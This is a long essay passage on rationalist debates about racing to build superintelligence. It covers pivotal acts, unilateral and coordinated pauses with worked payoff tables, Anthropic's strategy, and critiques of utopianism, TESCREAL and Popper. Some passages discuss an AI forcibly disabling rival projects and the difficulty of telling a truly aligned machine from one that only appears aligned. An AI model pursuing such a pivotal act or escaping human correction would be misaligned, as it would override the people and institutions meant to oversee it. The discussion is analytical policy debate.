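Several companies are competing to build a superintelligence, and each can decide only for itself whether to launch one. The calculations so far have instead treated the launch as a single decision that humanity makes together. Some of the people who run these companies think the technology could kill everyone, but would rather build it themselves than leave it to somebody less careful. Other rationalists think this reasoning keeps the race going.

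### The pivotal act

Yudkowsky arrived at the pivotal act by asking what a careful team should do the day after it builds a very powerful AI that does what the team asks. He assumed that other teams would be a few months or a couple of years behind, and that one of them would eventually build an AI that kills everyone. If the careful team's AI only wrote software and answered questions, it would do nothing to prevent that, so the team would have to use it to stop the others. Yudkowsky wanted the team to pick the smallest task that would do so.

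Eliezer Yudkowsky's usual example was an AI that destroys every graphics chip on Earth. He said he wouldn't choose that plan, and used it to show how powerful an AI would have to be to stop others from building a dangerous one. An AI that could do it would have to invent things no human could check, so the team that built it would already be trusting it with everyone's lives.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who had worked at MIRI, thought such a plan would do harm long before anyone had built the AI. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), he considered an organisation that plans to shut down all its competitors by force, perhaps by hacking their computers or wrecking their hardware. It would have to hire people who could tolerate being at odds with the rest of the world. Outsiders who knew its plan would not want to work with it, and its own staff would start to wonder which new colleagues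 might betray it. If it did get a powerful AI, it would feel pressure to strike before its competitors could defend themselves. Competitors who expected to be shut down would also have an extra reason to build the AI first.

Critch also objected that even if somebody has to stop the dangerous projects, it doesn't have to be an AI company. Governments close dangerous factories without owning better ones. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he proposed that many people and institutions change humanity's course through many separate acts. He accepted that this takes more coordination, but thought it might be more practical and would involve less extreme risks.

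Yudkowsky saw no sign of that coordination. In *AGI Ruin*, published that June, he argued, much as he had in 2001, that if all the powerful groups held back together, weaker ones would eventually catch up. He added that the heads of some large AI laboratories openly scorned safety. This was a fair description of 2022, when no major government was discussing limits on AI research. It was a reason to think Critch's plan was unworkable, but Yudkowsky thought his own was unworkable too, since nobody knew how to build an AI that would carry out a pivotal act safely. When MIRI had to choose in 2024, it chose to work for a treaty, which is much closer to what Critch had recommended.

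### The plans of 2026

*AI 2040*, a follow-up to *AI 2027* by the same group, describes several ways governments could respond to superintelligence. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists them in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*.

| Plan | What happens |
|---|---|
| A | The United States and China agree to slow down |
| B | The United States sabotages rival projects to gain time |
| C | The leader uses up its lead on safety work |
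| D | Everyone races |
| S | Everyone shuts development down |

The group recommends Plan A. Both countries would know where the world's large stocks of chips are, auditors would inspect every data centre, and researchers would publish their findings. If either country cheated, the other could destroy its computing power. Superintelligence would arrive in 2040, ten years later than the group otherwise expects. In the group's story, AI dominates the American presidential election of 2028 and the winner adopts a plan in 2029, so the deal is made about a year before it would be too late. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, calls Plan A the best plan anyone has written up, but doesn't think it is likely to happen.

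The group sympathises with Plan S but thinks a complete shutdown would be hard to win support for and unlikely to last. Nate Soares prefers Plan S. He expects that people using AI to work on alignment would settle on wrong answers, and he doubts they would listen to an honest AI that told them to back off. He still sees some value in trying Plan A, because it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S.

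Lifland wants the United States to pause on its own first and negotiate afterwards. The pause would allow more time and show China that the United States is serious. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing the race, and try to slow China down.

People often miss the difference between stopping together and stopping alone. In Alexander's dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter keeps proposing that America and China pause together, and an opponent keeps replying that China will race ahead while America pauses. In the autumn of 2026, Alexander had to argue about a pause by America alone.

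### Alexander's case against stopping alone

In *Against SURA*, Alexander named a position he thought had become the consensus among rationalists and effective altruists. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". It holds that a company worried about alignment must stop building more powerful AI even if it expects competitors to carry on. Worried employees should resign, including those who work on safety and those who think their company is better than the others. A worried country should ban or heavily restrict AI progress whatever other countries do.

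Alexander groups every kind of worldwide pause as Plan A and calls everything else Plan C. As Mowshowitz (2026) reconstructs his argument in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander agrees that Plan A is best. But he thinks it will probably fail, so in a large share of the futures where humanity survives, it does so through Plan C. He concludes that people should push for Plan A while preparing for Plan C, and should weigh any help to one plan against the harm to the other. He argues that SURA badly harms Plan C, because it takes the most worried people out of the companies that will build superintelligence if nobody stops them.

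Under Plan C, the careful companies race to widen their lead. When AI is about to become dangerous, they agree among themselves to pause and put all their effort into making one system safe. They release it at the last moment before a less careful company catches up.

Alexander thinks SURA makes sense only to someone who holds some combination of four beliefs: that Plan C is almost certain to fail, that racing is wrong in itself, that racing uses up time humanity needs, and that resignations help bring about a pause. He thinks SURA even makes a worldwide pause less likely. One possible reason is that a country that has already stopped has little to offer the other side in exchange for stopping too.

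In *Three Points on AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, the economics blogger Decker (2026) agrees with Alexander. Safety work takes money and time, and he thinks companies can do it only if they have a lead and some market power. He argues that if the leaders paused, those behind would catch up, and everybody would then take more risks. But Decker sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years. If he is right, a lead held today matters less than he suggests, because leads last only a few months and most of the companies could change places several times before AI became that dangerous.

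### When does one company's pause help?

A small example with invented numbers shows what the dispute depends on. Two companies are level in a race, and whichever launches a superintelligence first settles what happens to everyone. Each believes it is the more careful. It puts the risk of killing everyone at 30% if it launches first and 50% if the other does. If both pause for long enough to do more safety work, the risk falls to 10%. Here is the risk as either company sees it:

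| | The other company races | The other company pauses |
|---|---|---|
| This company races | 40% | 30% |
| This company pauses | 50% | 10% |

When both companies race, each has an even chance of launching first, so the risk is 40%, halfway between 30% and 50%. A company should race if it expects the other to race, because pausing would raise the risk to 50%, and it should pause if it expects the other to pause. Game theorists call this an assurance game. It is more hopeful than the lake of fish farms, where Steve gained by switching off his filter whatever his neighbours did, because a company that wants only to survive will stop if it trusts the other to stop. But real companies also want money and glory. If one of them wanted to be first badly enough to accept 20 extra percentage points of risk, it would race whatever the other did, and only an outside authority could stop it.

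Now suppose the other company will certainly race if this one does, but has a probability *p* of pausing if this one pauses. Racing means a 40% risk. Pausing means a 10% risk if the other company follows and a 50% risk if it doesn't, which averages to (50 − 40*p*)%. So this company should pause if it thinks *p* is above 25%, because the average risk is then below 40%.

The answer changes with how much more careful the company believes itself to be.

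| Risk if this company launches first | Risk if the other does | Chance of being followed that justifies a pause |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | Any chance at all |
| 39% | 41% | Over 3% |
| 30% | 50% | Over 25% |
| 20% | 60% | Over 40% |

If a company pauses and its competitor never follows, the pause only changes who leads if both are equally careful, and makes things worse if the competitor is more reckless. With several competitors, the company needs all of them to follow. If three competitors each have an independent 60% chance of pausing, the chance that all three pause is only about 22%.

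All this assumes that the company stops for good. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, says that Alexander attacked a weak version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a leading company announces that it has stopped training more capable models, and perhaps has also stopped smaller experiments on making them more capable. It moves the staff to alignment research and to products built on its existing models. It invites other companies and governments to join and to help tighten the definition of a pause, and it resumes training if they don't.

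A pause of this kind does much less harm if it fails. Suppose that it leaves the company with a 40% chance of launching first instead of 50%. The risk is then 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 50%, or 42%, only two percentage points higher than if it had never paused. The company should try it if the chance of being followed is above about 6%, and the chance is well above that even with the three unreliable competitors. Alexander's objection is much weaker here, but it still has some force because a company might lose more of its position than this, and investors or key staff might not wait to see what happened.

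Irving also disputes the idea that companies would find a conditional pause easier to agree to than an unconditional one. A company that has promised to stop if others do must decide whether they have. A competitor might announce a pause and keep training in secret, or it might have stopped only because it was short of chips that month. Companies don't usually act on such ambiguous evidence. A company that pauses unconditionally can define the pause to suit the way its own teams work, without first having to prove that others have stopped.

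The effect of a pause also depends on what the company stops. Lifland's colleagues estimated that delaying one large training run by six weeks while research continued would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, or slightly more. Anthropic has agreed to try waiting until each new model is 14 days old before using it for AI research. That would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept it up throughout. Small steps like these by one company directly cause very little delay, so their value depends mostly on whether others copy them.

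### If every company thinks it is the careful one

Both companies in the example used the same table, and each assumed it was the careful one. At least one of them is wrong. If a launch by either really carries a 40% risk, neither would lose anything by stopping alone, yet both keep racing because each wants to protect the world from the other.

Vitalik Buterin, who has considered Alexander one of his heroes since he was a teenager, made this the centre of his reply, *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He thinks Plan C makes the same argument as the cruder slogans of American technology founders who want to beat China: powerful AI is dangerous, we are the good guys, so we should build it first. Alexander sounds more reluctant, but in Buterin's view a competitor would see no difference in what Alexander's side does.

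Buterin used Alexander's earlier writing to argue against him. In the 2010s Alexander had distinguished weapons that work better for people who are right from weapons that work equally well for anyone. Reasoned argument is the first kind, at least in good conditions, and violence is the second. A lead in AI is also the second kind, since more chips help whoever owns them. Buterin judges a rule by whether the world would be better if everyone followed it. "Build it first if you trust yourself" fails this test badly, because nearly everyone trusts themselves. Chinese engineers could follow it as sincerely as Californians. Buterin has some sympathy for laboratories in China and elsewhere that publish their models for anyone to use. He blames a change of outlook among Bay Area AI thinkers, who he thinks used to look for terms that a large coalition could accept and now plan for a small one.

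This is a strong objection to racing, but it doesn't fully justify SURA. A policy of "pause, and resume if the others refuse" also passes Buterin's test, because if everyone followed it, everyone would stop.

Alexander replied that he had never been against bargaining. His first choice is for governments to agree on a pause, and his second is for the careful companies to agree on one among themselves. He objects to demanding that the better side surrender once the bargaining has failed. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes his comparisons. Alexander supports the Democrats as the lesser of two evils, although he thinks both parties lie constantly. He hates war, but wouldn't ask Ukraine's soldiers to desert. He would like every country to give up nuclear weapons, but wouldn't ask one to do so while its enemies kept theirs.

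Pace, who helps run LessWrong, thinks these comparisons leave out the main point, that the better side may also kill everyone. In one of his own comparisons, drug cartels in Mexico are arming to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens arms itself to do so first, promising to arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, if it breaks up the cartels' plot, should reward the citizens' militia or arrest its members too. In another, a company that worked on AI safety decides to build a doomsday device because its staff are more upright than those of the company already building one.

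Ukraine's army would not endanger humanity if Ukraine won, but a careful company's superintelligence might, so Pace's comparisons are closer on the point he cares about. But in the Mexican case he gives the decision to a government that can arrest both sides, whereas an employee of an AI company can leave but can't make anyone else leave. Pace's example is a good argument for regulating every company, including those with the best intentions, but it is less useful for deciding what the employee should do if no regulation is coming.

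### Is building it wrong in itself?

Mowshowitz argues that people helping to make something that might kill everyone should obviously stop, ideally while telling everyone else to stop, and that they need "a damn good reason" to carry on. Many people hold that some acts are wrong even when they would lead to a slightly better result. For example, a surgeon may not kill one patient to save two others with his organs, even if another surgeon would have done it anyway. Mowshowitz thinks risking everyone's life looks like one of these acts, although he doesn't usually reason that way. Someone who believes this doesn't need the payoff table to decide against building superintelligence.

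The comparison is imperfect because everyone agrees that the surgeon's patient will die, whereas many people at AI companies believe the risk is small or that their work reduces it. Rules against endangering others also usually allow some risk, such as the risk from driving. But AI companies impose a far larger risk than drivers do, by the estimates of some of the companies' own leaders, on people who have never agreed to it.

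Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that Plan C accounts for many of the ways in which humanity might survive, and calls this Alexander's best point, but he disagrees about what it implies for any one person. If every worried researcher left, the companies would lose the people most likely to object to a reckless launch, but if a few leave and explain why, those who remain may find it easier to make demands. He expects reasonable amounts of SURA to help both plans, though he isn't sure. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* makes a similar point about money. Far more of it goes into making a race safer than into stopping the race, so even a donor who doubts that anyone will stop it may do more good by giving an extra dollar to that effort.

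There is a little evidence that resignations get attention. In September 2026 the television journalist Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans. According to Soares, Amodei brought up Jacob Coxon, who had recently resigned, and insisted that Coxon's concerns were not mainly about Anthropic. Coxon rejected that account almost immediately. The head of a leading company thus felt he had to answer on television for one resignation, though that is still far from a pause in AI development.

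Some opponents of a public campaign worry about what an alarmed public would demand. Grace thinks this fear is overdone, and that people around her talk about the public as though it were a wild god that someone might wake. She also thinks it is far more important to stop dangerous AI soon than to avoid stopping too much AI.

People who build AI have motives for believing that they should build it. A commenter on *Plan 1 and Plan 2* listed several, including the desire for wealth, the wish to be important and the difficulty of doing nothing. The commenter suspected that the most powerful motive, after fear of looking strange, was the wish to feel in control. One could attribute the same motives to campaigners, including the wish to be important, but campaigners don't become rich if they are wrong, and their mistakes are easier to undo.

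### Anthropic's bet

Most of this argument is about Anthropic. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, LessWrong user CA23 (2026) tried to infer the company's plan from its behaviour. On this reading, Anthropic will race to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, pause to use its lead for alignment research, then let AI improve itself to superintelligence and gamble on a pivotal act.

Anthropic has not announced such a plan. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), it wrote that rapid progress might lead to AI that transforms the world, and that a wide range of public and private bodies should support safety research. It argued that a safety company would build the most advanced models because some of this research is possible only on them. If alignment turned out to be close to impossible, Anthropic said, its job would be to produce the evidence and sound the alarm. In his essay of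 30 November 2026, Amodei said that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He also called letting AI systems design their successors without human involvement "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company. His position is hard to reconcile with the last stage of CA23's account, unless competition pushes Anthropic into something its head now opposes.

CA23 makes several points in Anthropic's favour. Hardly anyone else has a complete plan for making humanity safe, and Anthropic's might even be the best one if the risk of misalignment is negligible. Its models behave better than OpenAI's, its commercial success gives it influence over policy, and it has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. The main objection is that Anthropic's lead may be less than a month when the company needs to use it.

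If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, as assumed earlier, a month of work would reduce a 30% risk to about 29.7%. If AI made the research ten times faster, the risk would fall to 27.5%, and if it made it fifty times faster, to about 19%. Plan C therefore depends on AI systems doing years of reliable alignment research in weeks, when nobody is yet sure that those systems are aligned. It also depends on a company being willing to stop when its competitors are a few weeks behind. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calls this ability "capability restraint". Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing only for himself, treats restraint as a separate requirement from making progress on safety and measuring the risk. A company could do both of those very well and still launch too early.

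Soares doesn't claim to know whether it is right to build a dangerous technology because you can do it more safely than others. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), he argues that anyone who does so has a greater responsibility to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. By this standard, a company that says it is trapped in a race should be among those calling most loudly for a way out. Amodei calls for rules that would slow the most dangerous kinds of development, but he also calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. Soares thinks this is far less than someone who takes the danger seriously should do.

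Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thinks Anthropic could be the best available option and still not be good enough. Its approach suits a world in which alignment is hard but competent people who care about it can solve it. If alignment is much harder than that, the careful company's lead only determines who makes the fatal mistake.

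## Is the project utopian, and would that count against it?

Rationalists argue fiercely about who should build a superintelligence and when, but they mostly agree about what an aligned one could bring. Nobody would have to die against their will or go without anything they needed, and humanity or its descendants would spread to other stars. Critics who call this utopian mean different things. Some think it is impossible. Some think it would be bad to live in, or good for only a few people. Others think that anyone who pursues a perfect end will excuse terrible acts along the way. These objections need separate answers, because a future could be possible and good to live in but still too dangerous to pursue.

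### The promised future

*Letter from Utopia* (Bostrom 2008) is written in the voice of a future being who asks today's humans to bring it into existence. It urges them to defeat disease and ageing and eventually move their minds into something more durable than a body, because any death before the end of the universe is "premature if your life is good". It also urges them to enlarge their minds beyond those of any genius, and to learn to reshape their emotions so that pleasure runs through everything they do. In 2003 Bostrom had estimated that 10²³ people might live like this at a time in our supercluster of galaxies, with ten billion around each of its roughly ten trillion stars.

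In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) supposes that people build superintelligence safely and use it well. It gives them what he calls "cornucopian wealth", nobody needs to work, and people can redesign human nature. The Independent reports that this condition could be years or millennia away.

Yudkowsky was more worried that paradise would be dull. He set out what he called Fun Theory in a series of posts that ended in January 2009. LessWrong's *Fun theory* describes it as partly a defence against the boredom of minds that have run out of challenges. Yudkowsky (2009), in *31 Laws of Fun*, advises anyone imagining a utopia to picture an ordinary day there, long after the initial excitement has faded. Never working again, in a city paved with gold, sounds wonderful to an exhausted peasant, but it might not be much fun two months later. He would get rid of drudgery but keep difficulty, so that people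 grow stronger over time, make things for themselves, and face lasting consequences. He wanted vastly superior minds kept well away from human affairs, since most people don't like being overshadowed. He preferred stable rules that apply to everyone over a machine that arranges each person's life.

He also distrusted any utopia that suited its author. In *Eutopia is Scary*, he describes his revulsion at inventing a world that suited him but probably wouldn't suit other people as well. He tried instead to imagine a better world in which he would feel out of place, as Benjamin Franklin would today.

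### Could it happen?

The astrophysicist and journalist Adam Becker argues in *More Everything Forever* (2025) that much of this future is fantasy. He doubts that superintelligence is near or that anyone will copy a mind into a computer. He also thinks the plan to settle Mars ignores conditions there, where the air is far too thin to breathe, the soil is poisonous and radiation reaches the ground. Becker points out that Earth was a better place to live even just after the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, since some mammals survived.

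He also objects to the idea of endless growth, and arithmetic supports him. If humanity's energy use grew by 2% a year, it would equal the Sun's output in about 1,500 years and the combined output of all the stars in the galaxy about 1,200 years after that. But the galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so even a fleet travelling at the speed of light would have reached only a small part of it by then. Even a superintelligence could not sustain growth at anything like the modern rate for more than a few thousand years.

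This is a good reply to someone who promises endless growth, but Bostrom's future needs only a large amount of growth, which could be slow. Becker's points about Mars also apply more to Elon Musk, who wants a city there, than to Bostrom, who expects many future people to be digital and so not to need air. Becker has to rely on his doubts about machine minds to answer Bostrom. AI's mathematical results of November 2026 weakened the case that superintelligence is far off, but they don't bear on whether a copied mind would be conscious.

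If Becker is right about space and people never leave Earth, the future will be far smaller than Bostrom hopes, but that hardly weakens the argument that extinction would destroy an enormous amount. Earth should stay habitable for very roughly another billion years. If ten billion people lived in each of those ten million centuries, that would be 10¹⁷ lives, more than ten million times the number of people now alive. Thorstad's point that humanity may not last long is a more serious objection to the argument. The risk-reduction argument doesn't depend on immortality or space travel either, since a machine that prevented plagues and nuclear wars would be worth having even if everyone still died at 90.

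### Would anyone want to live there?

In Bostrom's utopia, an AI could do everything better than people could, including improving people themselves. Tiny robots might exercise your body while you slept, and an AI might edit a new skill into your brain so that you didn't have to study. According to Hammerton's (2024) review of the book, also titled *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom treats the loss of jobs as a fairly shallow problem, which a culture of hobbies, friendship and art could solve. The deeper problem is that even hobbies would have no practical point.

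Bostrom is still optimistic. He suggests that lives could contain enough beauty and pleasure to make up for some loss of meaning, and that AI could set people challenges worth attempting. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz thinks a meaningful life has to produce something of value, which nobody could do if all human effort were redundant. Bostrom asks why loving and appreciating what is good wouldn't be enough. Hammerton finds Bostrom's view plausible but incomplete, because Bostrom never says how to weigh pleasure against meaning, so nobody can tell whether the gain would make up for the loss.

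Yudkowsky would avoid making people redundant by having the machine hold back. He thinks that telling people truths they haven't yet discovered for themselves doesn't always help them. That makes sense for a puzzle, but someone whose daughter has leukaemia wants the cure now and won't care who finds it. So the machine would have to decide which problems to leave to people, who would know that it could solve any of them. They might still find the work worthwhile, as plenty of people still climb mountains that have cable cars. Redundancy is therefore a real loss for some people, but it is a weak reason to let others go on dying of malaria.

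Émile Torres makes a much graver charge, that this utopia would end humanity. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?*, Torres argues that even in the best outcome of the race to general AI, "our species is sidelined, marginalized, disempowered and eliminated". Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer, told Religion News Service that Yudkowsky was "one of the most profoundly anti-death people I have ever met", and objected to Torres calling people like him pro-extinction. Brennan said Torres is free to think that a digital copy with Brennan's memories and personality would not be Brennan.

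Torres and Brennan disagree partly about what counts as extinction. If everyone slowly chose to become something else, *Homo sapiens* would disappear without anyone being killed. Arena Magazine's *a solved world* argues that Bostrom's utopia would be home mostly to new kinds of mind, because humans who lived to see it would want to change. Torres considers this elimination, whereas Bostrom compares it to a baby growing into an adult. A more practical problem is that nobody has shown that people who refused to change could live safely among much more powerful beings. Still, wanting people to be able to change is different from wanting them to die. The charge of favoring extinction better fits effective accelerationism, a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. One of its early websites declared "no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure".

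### The TESCREAL argument

Torres used to be a transhumanist and wrote alongside some of the movement's best-known figures. Torres and Timnit Gebru, who studies the harms of AI, coined the name TESCREAL in 2023 from the initials of seven movements. They set out the full argument in the journal *First Monday* in 2024.

| Movement | Main idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | Use technology to overcome the limits of body and mind |
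| Extropianism | Settle space and create many kinds of posthuman mind |
| Singularitarianism | Superhuman machine intelligence is coming, and people should help it along |
| Cosmism, in its modern form | Merge with technology and spread through the universe |
| Rationalism | Learn to form true beliefs and make better decisions |
| Effective altruism | Use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible |
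| Longtermism | Give great moral weight to effects on the far future |

Gebru and Torres begin with a history of eugenics, which *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises. In their account, the first wave began with the Victorian scientist Francis Galton. Eugenicists encouraged people with favoured traits to have children and tried to stop those they considered unfit. The second wave came in the 1990s, when biotechnology raised the prospect of improving people within a single generation. Gebru and Torres place the TESCREAL bundle in this second wave. They argue that its movements descend from transhumanism, which eugenicists developed, and share members, an expectation of either utopia or doom, and a preoccupation with IQ.

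They then argue that these beliefs drive the race to build general AI. In their account, billionaires who hold some of these beliefs have put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle's causes, and talk of saving humanity lets AI companies present themselves as safety organisations while their products harm people now. They say poor and marginalised groups suffer most from biased systems and from data centres' use of resources. *Whose Safety?* (2026) adds that the promised utopia is presented as liberating everyone but rests on an idea of "Man" that leaves out Black and marginalised people. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) reports that some AI ethics researchers conclude that these ideologies undermine the legitimacy of alignment research as a whole.

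### Does a shared history mean a shared error?

The clearest link to eugenics is Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957. Globaia notes that he was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. But he also helped to found the World Wildlife Fund in 1961, and people don't think worse of wildlife conservation because of his eugenics. Ronald Fisher, another eugenicist, worked out much of the theory of randomised experiments, on which modern medicine depends. A bad origin is a reason to check whether an old mistake has survived, but it doesn't show that one has.

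Eugenicists ranked people's worth by heredity, held false beliefs about race, and persuaded governments to sterilise people by force, including more than 60,000 in the United States. Some of that contempt survives in the movements Gebru and Torres describe. In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for a 1996 email in which he used a racial slur and asserted that black people were less intelligent than white people. Gebru and Torres also point to support among these movements for Charles Murray, whose writing on race and IQ many scholars consider racist. This is good evidence about particular people, but it doesn't show how common such views are among the thousands who read LessWrong.

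The eugenicists' wish to improve people has survived too. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that a pause would give humanity time to make people smarter, which is similar to Galton's aim. They don't propose to stop anyone from having children, and that is a very large moral difference from the eugenicists. But it is still unclear what would happen to families who couldn't afford the improvement or didn't want it.

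The argument for fearing an unaligned machine contains none of this and doesn't rank human beings, so its strength doesn't depend on Galton's ideas.

Philosophy Now's *Immortality and A Galactic Future* traces transhumanism partly to another source, the original Russian cosmists, who inspired the Soviet space programme. Their founder, Nikolai Fedorov, was a Christian philosopher who thought science should aim to resurrect everyone who had ever lived. It is hard to call him a eugenicist, since he wanted to bring back the sick and the poor along with everyone else.

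### Lumping people together

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan concedes that the acronym is useful for identifying beliefs that opponents in the AI debate share. Yudkowsky wants AI research stopped, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that people who delay it are responsible for deaths. Both assume that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that minds descended from ours could settle the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose disagreements would seem less striking to a medieval peasant than their shared belief in elections.

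Brennan complains that Torres treats the assumptions behind a debate as if everyone in it held all of them. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to live forever or settle Mars. The surveys of LessWrong readers described earlier support this, since only a minority plainly called themselves effective altruists and very few had made plans to be frozen after death. The movements share money and friends, but they don't overlap enough for anyone to infer one belief from another.

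AI's early history also weakens the claim that the bundle drives the race. Seth Lazar, a philosopher of machine intelligence, told Religion News Service that TESCREAL is "highly polemical" and leaves out many strands of that history. Computer scientists were trying to build machines with general intelligence in the 1950s, long before most of these movements existed. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Armies and large companies then paid for much of the research for their own reasons. Torres answered that the idea was relatively new and increasingly used, and that some anger was reasonable towards a movement so dangerous and powerful. Neither reply explains Simon's ambition. Gebru and Torres do allow that many people working on general AI don't share these beliefs. The early history of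 DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic supports only the smaller claim that the bundle helped some people to start or fund AI companies.

Gebru and Torres make one argument that would hold even if all their claims about the history of eugenics were false. According to their paper's abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints, nobody can properly test an "undefined" system for safety. An engineer can test a bridge because she knows what it has to carry, but a machine meant to do anything has no such specification. Companies can check a general system for particular dangers, such as whether it will help make a biological weapon, but they find only the dangers they think to look for. Yudkowsky and Soares have a similar worry. Gebru and Torres recommend building systems with well-defined jobs.

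### Whose values?

Even if engineers could give a superintelligence any goal they liked, the people likely to do this are less religious than most. In a 2019 survey of effective altruists, 86% were atheist, agnostic or otherwise non-religious, whereas about 73% of humanity is Christian, Muslim, Hindu or Buddhist. Discussions of alignment often take their examples from what secular people want, such as staying alive or getting a pizza delivered. But a devout Muslim may care more about reaching heaven than about anything on Earth, and a Buddhist may be trying to escape from wanting things. An AI learns what people want from their choices and reactions, but it can't observe how anyone reacts to an afterlife.

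The two sides may not agree about what a catastrophe is. *Christians and effective altruism* points out that Christians already have beliefs about how humanity ends, and that these don't include an AI releasing a plague. They also don't share the view of many secular people that everything valuable would be lost if humanity ended. A Christian has other strong reasons to oppose killing eight billion people, but may not accept that preventing it matters more than saving souls.

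Coherent Extrapolated Volition, Yudkowsky's plan to follow what people would want if they knew more, seems to avoid taking sides on religion, because if God exists, better-informed people would know it and want the machine to act accordingly. A believer might reply that some truths come through faith or revelation, so a machine that counts only scientific evidence as knowledge has prejudged the question. A machine that acted on people's present beliefs would avoid that problem, but it might shield those beliefs from every doubt.

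Another possibility is to let people live by different values in different places. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a framework in which people could form whatever communities they liked and leave those they disliked. Scott Alexander imagined a similar system in 2014, an archipelago with an island for every way of life and a central government that protected people's right to leave. A superintelligence could enforce that right far better than any existing state. This would probably satisfy more people than a single utopia, but it isn't neutral. Parents who believe that leaving the faith means damnation will not think it a fair compromise to guarantee their children the right to leave. Someone would also have to decide how much children must be taught about the other islands.

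### Popper's objection

The philosopher Karl Popper distinguished two ways of improving society in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). A utopian engineer decides what the ideal society would look like and rebuilds everything to match. A piecemeal engineer looks for the worst evils of the present and changes one institution at a time, for instance by introducing health insurance. If the insurance scheme fails, people can see that and repair it.

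Popper thought the utopian method would go wrong even with kind people in charge. Rebuilding a whole society changes so much at once that nobody can tell which change caused which result. It also requires a few people to hold great power for a long time. They will have to ignore many complaints to get anything done, so they won't hear about the suffering they cause. Since no science can settle what the ideal society is, people with rival ideals tend to end up fighting.

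Torres also asks what believers might do if the end is paradise: "what exactly is off the table for protecting and preserving this end?" Brennan replies that Torres has found many disturbing thought experiments but very little disturbing conduct. Effective altruism's large funders still pay for malaria nets, and the career advisers at the charity 80,000 Hours tell people not to take harmful jobs. Brennan adds that Torres also has a utopia, though a vague one, and has called for a complete halt to technological innovation, which would lead to many deaths. That is a fair criticism of Torres, but it doesn't apply to the narrower advice that Torres and Gebru give about well-defined systems.

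Sam Bankman-Fried reasoned in just the way Torres fears. In 2022 he told the economist Tyler Cowen that he would accept a gamble with a 51% chance of doubling the value of the world and a 49% chance of destroying it, and that he would keep playing. After ten rounds, the chance that anything was left would be about one in 840. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2023. Effective altruists condemned the fraud, and nobody can be sure that his philosophy caused it.

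Yudkowsky had warned against such reasoning in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008). He argued that evolution made people good at convincing themselves that seizing power is for everyone's benefit, so someone who concludes that a terrible act would serve the greater good should suspect the conclusion. He limited this warning to humans, and thought that an AI without this weakness could be right to kill one innocent person to save five. His rule would therefore restrain the people who build a superintelligence, but not necessarily the superintelligence itself. Outsiders would also find it hard to tell a machine that was free of the weakness from one that only seemed to be.

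Rationalists have a better answer to Popper's complaint about blueprints. Bostrom's letter-writer has "no blueprint for Utopia", fears that pursuing it will bring out the worst in people, and tells them to change course if it becomes dangerous. Yudkowsky wanted programmers to have no special say over what is good. Toby Ord has suggested that humanity should first make itself safe and then spend a long time working out what it wants. The risk-reduction argument also starts, as Popper would, with evils that nearly everyone wants to prevent, such as plague and nuclear war.

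But Popper's other reasons don't depend on a blueprint. A superintelligence that kept every option open would have to stop anyone who tried to close one, so it would need at least as much power as a utopian government. Its makers would have to choose how it interprets people's wishes, and a mistake there could affect everything at once. Popper thought people should ask how to limit the damage done by bad rulers and remove them without bloodshed, rather than ask who should rule. Asking whose values a superintelligence should have repeats the mistake he saw in asking who should rule. Even a machine with excellent values might be wrong about some things, and people would need a way to find out and overrule it. Leaving open what counts as good escapes Popper's objection only if people can still correct the machine or switch it off after they have seen what it does.

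By that standard, launching a superintelligence that nobody could later stop is about as far from piecemeal engineering as people could get. Yudkowsky and Soares use nearly the same reasoning to argue for their ban, since they think humanity would get only one real test. A worldwide ban would also be a sweeping change, with inspectors in every country, but governments could repeal it if it went badly. A follower of Popper would prefer the ban to the launch, but would probably most prefer a series of limited systems that people could test and withdraw one at a time.

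## Is the project a religion?

Rationalists talk about the end of the world, living among the stars without ageing, and a machine whose goals will determine which happens. This reminds many people of religion. Émile Torres, who calls the TESCREAL movements a "secular religion", left evangelical Christianity and then took up transhumanism. Torres told Religion News Service that transhumanism filled "a religion-shaped hole". Some critics treat the likeness as a reason to ignore the warnings about AI.

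### What counts as a religion

The Victorian anthropologist Edward Tylor defined religion as belief in spiritual beings. Under this kind of definition, which scholars call substantive, the rationalists' project is not a religion, because the superintelligence they expect would be a physical machine that someone would have to build. Most LessWrong readers are atheists. Yudkowsky told the science writer John Horgan, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, that humanity should treat religion as a mistake, say "Oops" and get on with life.

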